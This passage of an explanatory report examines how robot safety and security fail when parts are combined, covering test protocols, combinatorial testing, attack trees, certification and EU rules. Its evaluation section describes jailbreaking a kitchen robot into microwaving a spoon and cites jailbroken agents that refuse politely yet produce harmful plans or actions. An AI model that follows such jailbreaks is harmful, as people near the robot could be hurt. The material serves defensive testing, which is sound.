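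Recovery is hard to measure in simulation. After a simulated robot drops a glass, the researcher resets the kitchen and the glass is whole again. Feng and colleagues warn that a benchmark overstates recovery if it counts such resets. Simulators also commonly assume that sensors are calibrated, delays are fixed and motors always respond the same way. A compositional failure may depend on one of these assumptions being false.

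### Gaps in evaluation, and four levels of testing

Gong and colleagues list four weaknesses in how researchers evaluate the security and privacy of robots that use foundation models. First, researchers lack a shared benchmark that covers attacks, defences and privacy, so most use their own test set-ups. Second, their measures differ, so the survey uses qualitative labels in its tables where the reported numbers are not comparable. Third, few studies of defences report how much a defence degrades the robot's normal work. Without that figure, a reader who saw only RoboSafe's harm rate would think it clearly the best choice. Fourth, most evaluations take place in simulation or on a small range of robots.

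Another survey, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici's *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (2025), found that only a few of the 89 papers it reviewed examined attacks that span more than one subsystem. Researchers also typically tested sensor defences against one type of attack at a time.

Gong and colleagues suggest a four-level protocol to make results comparable. For example, a tester might try to trick a kitchen robot into heating a metal spoon in the microwave.

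| Level | What the tester checks | A fault that might first appear here |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Whether the model agrees to do it | Weak safety training |
| Plan | Whether the steps would put the spoon in and start the oven | A polite refusal followed by a harmful plan |
| Simulation | Whether the simulated oven runs with the spoon inside | A missing check between planner and controller |
| Physical execution | Whether the real robot does it | A late message or a drifting sensor |

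The protocol is only a proposal, and the survey does not specify tasks or pass marks. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) defines measures that would suit two of the levels. If $P$ is the share of attacks that produce a plan meeting the attacker's goal, and $E$ is the share that achieve the goal, then $P - E$ measures how much the attack success rate drops between planning and execution.

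In *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a GPT-based agent rejected 84.9% of jailbroken instructions to harm people and carried out only 0.6%. The paper attributes the 0.6% figure to the agent's difficulty in completing the actions, so a more capable agent might carry out more of them.

The difference $P - E$ can also hide compositional failures. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks produce a harmful plan, and later stages stop 30 of them. In 10 other cases, the plan is harmless, but a mismatch between the planner and the gripper causes harm anyway. Then $P = 40\%$ and $E = 20\%$, and the 20-point difference looks as if the later stages only filtered out harmful plans. A tester would have to record the plan and the outcome of each case to see that the later stages prevented 30 harms and created 10. Running the expensive physical tests only on cases that had already failed in text would miss those 10 new harms.

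### Fifteen tests instead of 1.6 million

A tester also has to choose which conditions to run. Suppose a robot has 13 settings, such as lighting, speed limit, network delay and planner version, each with three possible values. Testing all $3^{13} = 1{,}594{,}323$ combinations at ten minutes each would take about 30 years.

Combinatorial interaction testing needs fewer tests because it covers every small group of values instead of every full combination. The 13 settings form 78 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 702 pairs of values. Each test covers 78 of them, one for each pair of settings. A well-known set of 15 tests covers all 702 and would take two and a half hours.

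That is much better than the common method of changing one setting at a time from the normal configuration. That method needs 27 tests but covers only 390 pairs of values, because it never combines two unusual values. It would miss, for instance, a fault that appears only when the light is poor and the network is slow.

Pairwise coverage still misses faults that need three values. Consider the floor-plan robot again, which leaks the plan only if it has a camera, wheels and a network link. Four tests cover every pair of values:

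| Test | Camera | Wheels | Network link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

In any two columns, all four combinations of on and off occur, but no test switches on all three parts, so the robot passes. Another set of four tests, with everything on in one and a single part on in each of the others, covers the pairs equally well and would find the leak. A tester who asks only for pairwise coverage could get either set. (LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives an example from office computers, in which four tests cover every pair but never run Windows on an Intel processor with one of two network protocols.)

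With 13 settings, there are 7,722 combinations of three values. Each test covers 286 of them, so 15 tests can cover at most 4,290, or 56%. Covering all combinations of three or more values takes more tests. NIST, the US standards institute, reviewed six studies of software failures and found none that involved more than four to six interacting values. It suggested that covering all combinations of that size would probably detect nearly all faults.

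Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) limit such claims to software whose variables each have only a few distinct values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. Robots often meet neither condition. For example, network delay is continuous, and a robot that works with delays of 0.1 and 0.3 seconds might fail at 0.2 seconds if two messages then arrive in the wrong order.

One of the SROS2 failures also depended on the order of events: a robot kept a permission because its program was already running when the owner withdrew the permission. A test table with the columns "permission withdrawn" and "program running" would not distinguish that case from one where the owner withdrew the permission before the program started. A model checker, like the one used to find this failure, handles such cases better.

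The argument is weaker still if someone may attack the robot. A fault that requires particular values of all 13 settings may never occur by accident, so the tester can reasonably ignore it if accidents are the only concern. But an attacker who can influence the settings and knows which 15 combinations the manufacturer tested can choose one of the other 1,594,308.

### Attack trees for teams of robots

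Attack trees help testers concentrate on what an attacker would do. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, and the branches below it are steps that could achieve it, alone or together. SESAME, an EU-funded project, partly automated the construction of these trees for teams of robots. Papoutsakis, Hatzivasilis and colleagues (2025), in *SESAME*, describe a method with seven stages:

1. Describe the system, using a questionnaire and a network scanner.
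2. Look up known vulnerabilities of its components in public databases.
3. Match each vulnerability to known types of attack.
4. List a countermeasure for each attack.
5. Construct template trees of common attacks.
6. Generate attack trees for this system.
7. Turn the trees into programs that monitor the robots while they work.

In the automated part of stage 6, software links attacks into chains using a public catalogue that records which attacks can precede or follow others. A search tool found 11 known vulnerabilities in ROS, including two of the SROS2 information leaks described earlier, and the software formed four trees from the related attacks.

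Security experts still build the template trees by hand. In one example, the attacker wants to publish malicious messages to the robots. One step is to intercept the robots' communications. An attacker who does this and also controls a compromised robot can inject messages. This is another joint rule of the kind Spera's model describes.

In the final stage, a program receives alerts from an intrusion detector and follows the tree upwards to check whether the attacker could now reach the goal. The project applied its method to drones inspecting a power station in Cyprus and to delivery robots for hospitals. For security reasons, Papoutsakis and colleagues did not publish the vulnerabilities they found in these systems and used public ROS flaws as examples instead, so outsiders cannot judge how complete the trees were.

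The method's main weakness for compositional risk is that it starts from a database of vulnerabilities. Such a database lists defective components, so the resulting trees mostly show how one defect leads to another. No database would list a planner that works in newtons or a driver that works in pounds-force, because neither is defective on its own. The questionnaire asks how the components are connected and which protocols they use, which may partly fill this gap. Papoutsakis and colleagues say that the answers can reveal vulnerabilities "not present in any individual component", but somebody would still have to recognise the mismatch in units.

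### An illustrative test of three updates

In this invented example, a hospital robot must stay at least half a metre from people. It drives at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Its operator wants to install a planner that raises the speed to 1.5 metres per second, an image recogniser that adds 0.2 seconds to the reaction time, and an encrypted link that adds another 0.2 seconds. A person steps out 1.7 metres ahead.

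The engineer first tests each of the three new parts on a bench against its own specification, and all three pass. The engineer then tests the robot against the same distance requirement with every combination of old and new parts. A robot moving at speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and braking deceleration $a$, travels $vt + v^2/2a$ before it stops.

| New parts installed | Distance from the person |
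|---|---|
| None | 1.25 m |
| Planner | 0.84 m |
| Recogniser | 1.05 m |
| Link | 1.05 m |
| Planner and recogniser | 0.54 m |
| Planner and link | 0.54 m |
| Recogniser and link | 0.85 m |
| All three | 0.24 m |

Each update passes alone and in every pair, but all three fail together. Pairwise testing could have missed this failure. With only three updates, the engineer can test all eight combinations.

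Real distances would vary, so each combination needs many runs. Even if the robot passes all 100 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The engineer should also repeat the runs while someone floods the wireless network with traffic, then subtract the same combination's failure rate on a quiet network. *ReasonBreak* (2026) uses a similar subtraction for self-driving models, so that ordinary variation between runs does not count as a successful attack. With 100 runs of each combination under both conditions, at two minutes a run, the test would take 53 hours. The engineer could do most of the runs in simulation and repeat the failures and near misses on the real robot, using a dummy.

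The table also helps in choosing which part to replace with its old version. Any one of the old parts would satisfy the requirement. Restoring the old planner leaves a margin of 35 centimetres, while restoring any other part leaves only 4, which a small extra delay would use up.

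## Certifying the parts and certifying the whole

Even with an accurate certificate for each of its three updates, the hospital robot would have stopped too close to the person. A certificate covers a stated product in a stated configuration, and usually depends on assumptions about the product's surroundings. A buyer may therefore learn little from it about a robot that contains the product.

### A kernel without its hardware

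*A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (DiLuoffo and Michalson, 2021) gives the example of Green Hills' INTEGRITY, an operating-system kernel that keeps programs in isolated compartments. It earned EAL 6+ under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating IT security. The scale ends at 7 and reflects how thoroughly evaluators examined a product. The configuration included a PowerPC processor and a PCI card, but the evaluators assessed only the software, excluding device drivers and applications.

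Suppose a robot runs a speech program and a network program in separate compartments. The kernel stops the network program from reading the speech program's memory, but both programs may use the same processor cache. If small timing differences reveal how the speech program has used the cache, private information can still leak to the network program. The kernel's certificate would remain accurate, because the evaluators never examined the processor. In assume-guarantee terms, the kernel's guarantee depends on an assumption about the hardware that somebody else has to check.

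DiLuoffo and Michalson found no existing set of metrics that covers a whole robot. They propose combining evidence about hardware, software, AI and suppliers in a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one fact depends on others. A yes-or-no fact with $k$ direct yes-or-no causes needs $2^k$ probabilities, or 1,024 for ten causes, so they limit the number of causes. The model could therefore leave out a failure that needs more components than the limit allows.

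### Why security levels do not average

IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial automation, has separate requirements for components (part 4-2) and systems (part 3-3). Analog Devices lists four component types: software applications, host devices, embedded devices and network devices. Security levels run from 1, for protection against casual or accidental misuse, to 4, for protection against sophisticated attackers with extensive resources. Engineers assign these levels separately in seven areas, such as user authentication and data confidentiality. They also distinguish between the level a system needs, the level it is capable of, and the level it achieves once installed.

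A system's level can be higher than that of its weakest part or lower than that of every part, as in this invented example:

| Area | Arm | Camera | Planner | Assembled robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying users | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Controlling what users may do | 3 | 3 | 3 | Below 3 |

In the first row, the integrator puts the camera behind a gateway that identifies everyone who connects. The camera's weakness then matters much less, provided nobody can reach it another way. In the second row, the arm allows only experienced operators to run it at full speed. The arm and planner each control their own users properly, but the planner sends every user's commands to the arm through one account, so the arm cannot distinguish a trainee from an expert.

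Averaging the levels would be worse than taking the lowest, because an attacker needs only one way in. The levels are also only ranks, so level 4 is not twice as secure as level 2. DiLuoffo and Michalson similarly argue that any trust score, even a detailed one, is fundamentally qualitative if engineers choose its features or weights ad hoc.

### What ISO 10218 asks of the integrator

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, makes the integrator, the company that assembles the robot cell, responsible for the whole cell. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) is for robot manufacturers. It leaves hazards that come from the application, such as welding or laser cutting, to Part 2, which is for integrators.

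In Part 2, ISO (2025) defines a robot application as the robot system together with its workpieces, task program and supporting machinery. The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be validated as collaborative. This is sensible, since an arm that limits its own force may be safe to touch when it is empty but dangerous when it holds a knife.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 edition with the 2011 edition. The integrator's risk assessment must now consider 22 kinds of task, up from 10, including software integration and changes to the application. If the design allows the robot to touch people, the integrator must measure the contact forces and pressures. The integrator must also protect the settings of safety functions, partly with checksums that reveal unauthorised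 changes.

The 2011 edition did not cover cybersecurity. The integrator must now assess cyber threats, guard the controls against unauthorised access, and tell the user about protections such as firewalls and recovery plans. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an Analog Devices engineer who worked on the revision writes that the standard refers to IEC TS 63074, which defers to IEC 62443. The engineer would have preferred more emphasis on IEC 62443. The main cybersecurity clause of Part 2 takes up less than a page of a document more than 220 pages long. ISO (2026) still lists its planned guidance on using Part 2 as a committee draft.

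The standard covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not apply to household, medical or public service robots, so the kitchen robots and vacuum cleaners in earlier examples would need other standards.

### Which EU rules apply now

ISO standards are voluntary, but EU law can give them legal weight. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the EU listed the 2025 edition in its Official Journal on September 7, 2026. Authorities now presume that a machine built to the standard meets the corresponding requirements of the 2006 Machinery Directive. CEN's *EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the European version of Part 2, limits this presumption to listed clauses and to the standard's scope.

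The Machinery Regulation, due to replace the Directive on January 20, 2027, adds a section called "Protection against corruption". Under the section as adopted in 2023, connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical to safety and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must also be able to show which safety software is installed on it and collect evidence of changes.

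The rule about connecting devices comes closest in these texts to regulating compositional risk, because it applies even if neither device is defective. But it covers only hazardous situations, so a connection that leaked a floor plan would not breach it.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Article 13 (reproduced by Springlex) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they build in third-party components, so that the components do not compromise the product's cybersecurity. According to Sorena's *component due diligence*, a summary of the European Commission's guidance from January 2026, components do not need a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. The manufacturer must also assess the cybersecurity risks of the finished product and include the assessment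 in its technical documentation. This assessment may be part of one that another EU law requires.

The due diligence rule seems to address propagation, since it is about components that compromise the product. Assessing the finished product is more useful against compositional risk, because a manufacturer cannot do it just by collecting the suppliers' certificates.

| Instrument | Position on December 5, 2026 |
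|---|---|
| IEC 62443 and ISO 10218 | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires them |
| Machinery Directive | Applies to new machinery |
| Machinery Regulation | Main duties due to start on January 20, 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 11, 2026; most other duties start on December 11, 2027 |

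The EU amended the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), in 2026, and the official consolidated text is dated May 29, 2026. The official page for the Cyber Resilience Act also records a change, but its current consolidated version is still dated November 20, 2024.

The timing is awkward for integrators because the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 gets its legal status from a Directive that is about to expire. The Analog Devices engineer was unsure whether the standard already needed revision for the new Regulation.

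### A camera update

Suppose an integrator builds a factory cell in which a certified arm hands parts to a worker. A certified safety camera stops the arm when the worker comes too close, and a cloud planner decides the order of the parts. The camera's supplier then releases a security update that encrypts the camera's messages and slows its response by 0.2 seconds.

A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that safety standards commonly assume, gets 32 centimetres closer in that time. If the integrator left a margin of only 20 centimetres, the worker could reach the arm while it is still moving. The camera may still meet its specification if its certificate allows the longer response time. The integrator could have avoided the problem by designing for the longest response time the certificate allows instead of the one measured during installation.

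| Instrument | What the camera supplier reassesses | What the integrator or factory reassesses |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | The update's security, and whether the certificate covers the new version | Whether the cell still reaches its target levels |
| ISO 10218 | Nothing, since the standard covers robots and cells | The cell's risks and its separation distances |
| Machinery Regulation, once it applies | The camera, if sold as a safety component | Whether the update is a "substantial modification" of the cell |
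| Cyber Resilience Act, once it fully applies | The camera's cybersecurity risks | The cell's cybersecurity risks, if the integrator sold the cell under its own name |

Several of these duties are uncertain in practice. ISO 10218 addresses the integrator, but the integrator may have left the factory years ago. ISO notes that users can take on other roles, so a factory that installs the update presumably takes on the integrator's work. But if the camera updates itself overnight, nobody at the factory has decided to change anything.

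iTeh Standards summarises the Machinery Regulation as requiring a new conformity assessment after a substantial physical or digital modification that affects safety. The Regulation itself defines a substantial modification more narrowly, as a change that the original manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. If an update put a worker in danger but the factory could restore the safety margin just by slowing the robot arm, the update might not count as a substantial modification.

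Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. The definition does not make clear whether that would be the supplier who sent the update or the factory that accepted it. It is also unclear how specific a plan must be. For example, an integrator who wrote "the camera will receive updates" in the original assessment had foreseen an update, but not that it would slow the camera.

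The Cyber Resilience Act requires due diligence "when integrating" components, which leaves some doubt about whether the integrator must repeat it after every automatic update. The slower response may not be a cybersecurity risk, because no attacker is involved. A factory that built the cell for its own use has probably not placed a product on the market. In that case it would not have a manufacturer's duties under this act, but the Machinery Regulation does cover machines that companies build for themselves.

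The position changes again if the cloud planner's supplier makes the update. The Cyber Resilience Act treats remote processing as part of a product if the product can't perform one of its functions without that processing and the manufacturer either designed the processing or was responsible for its design. A planner built to the integrator's order would probably qualify, but a standard subscription to another company's service probably would not. The integrator would still have to consider the risks of relying on such a service.

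A change to the planner could also go undetected by the technical checks. The Machinery Regulation requires evidence of changes to software installed on the machine, but the planner runs elsewhere. The checksums in ISO 10218 would stay the same because the safety settings would not have changed. A contract could close much of this gap by requiring suppliers to announce updates in advance and let the factory test or postpone them.

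### Assessing safety and security together

The camera update improved security but reduced safety. In *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020) observe that security patches are common but people rarely consider how they affect safety. They argue for coordinating safety and security assessments.

Safety engineers and security specialists measure risk differently, which is part of the difficulty. Safety engineers traditionally multiply the likelihood of a hazard by its severity. Security specialists also consider who might attack, what access they have, and losses such as stolen information. A low rate of random faults therefore does not protect a robot from an attacker who can cause the same faults deliberately.

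Protective measures can also conflict. Gleirscher and colleagues warn that access controls might block data needed to keep people safe. One of their industrial partners uses collaborative robots for arc welding, and electrical interference from the welding could disrupt wireless authentication. The welder and the authentication system might each work as specified, but together they could lock out an authorised operator.

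In *Impact of security on safety*, Karachristou and Clark give the example of a camera that recognises operators' faces, which improves authentication but also gives attackers a new way in. An attacker could also trigger a robot's safety features to stop production. Karachristou and Clark recommend repeating the threat analysis whenever someone adds or removes part of the system.

Gleirscher and colleagues describe a method in which safety and security teams work separately but meet at agreed "synchronisation points" to exchange information and settle trade-offs. This seems more practical than merging the teams, since each keeps its own expertise. If the factory had held such a meeting before installing the camera update, the security team could have reported the extra 0.2 seconds and the safety team could have recalculated the distance. The technical report IEC TR 63069 describes another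 approach, which is to establish a security perimeter and analyse safety inside it. But a perimeter would not have stopped the camera update, because it came from a legitimate supplier.

The teams can exchange only what they know, and suppliers often don't document their assumptions. Gleirscher and colleagues expect integrators to struggle to get good documentation, because a collaborative robot contains parts from several vendors, who in turn rely on other vendors. A patch may arrive only as an executable. An integrator could time the camera before and after installing the patch, but might not discover that the patch's developers assumed the network had no other cameras.

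Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 now requires robot manufacturers to give detailed technical data for every safety function, and that it includes a template with response times. The standard places no such duty on the makers of the camera and the cloud planner, so the integrator has to ask them for the same information.
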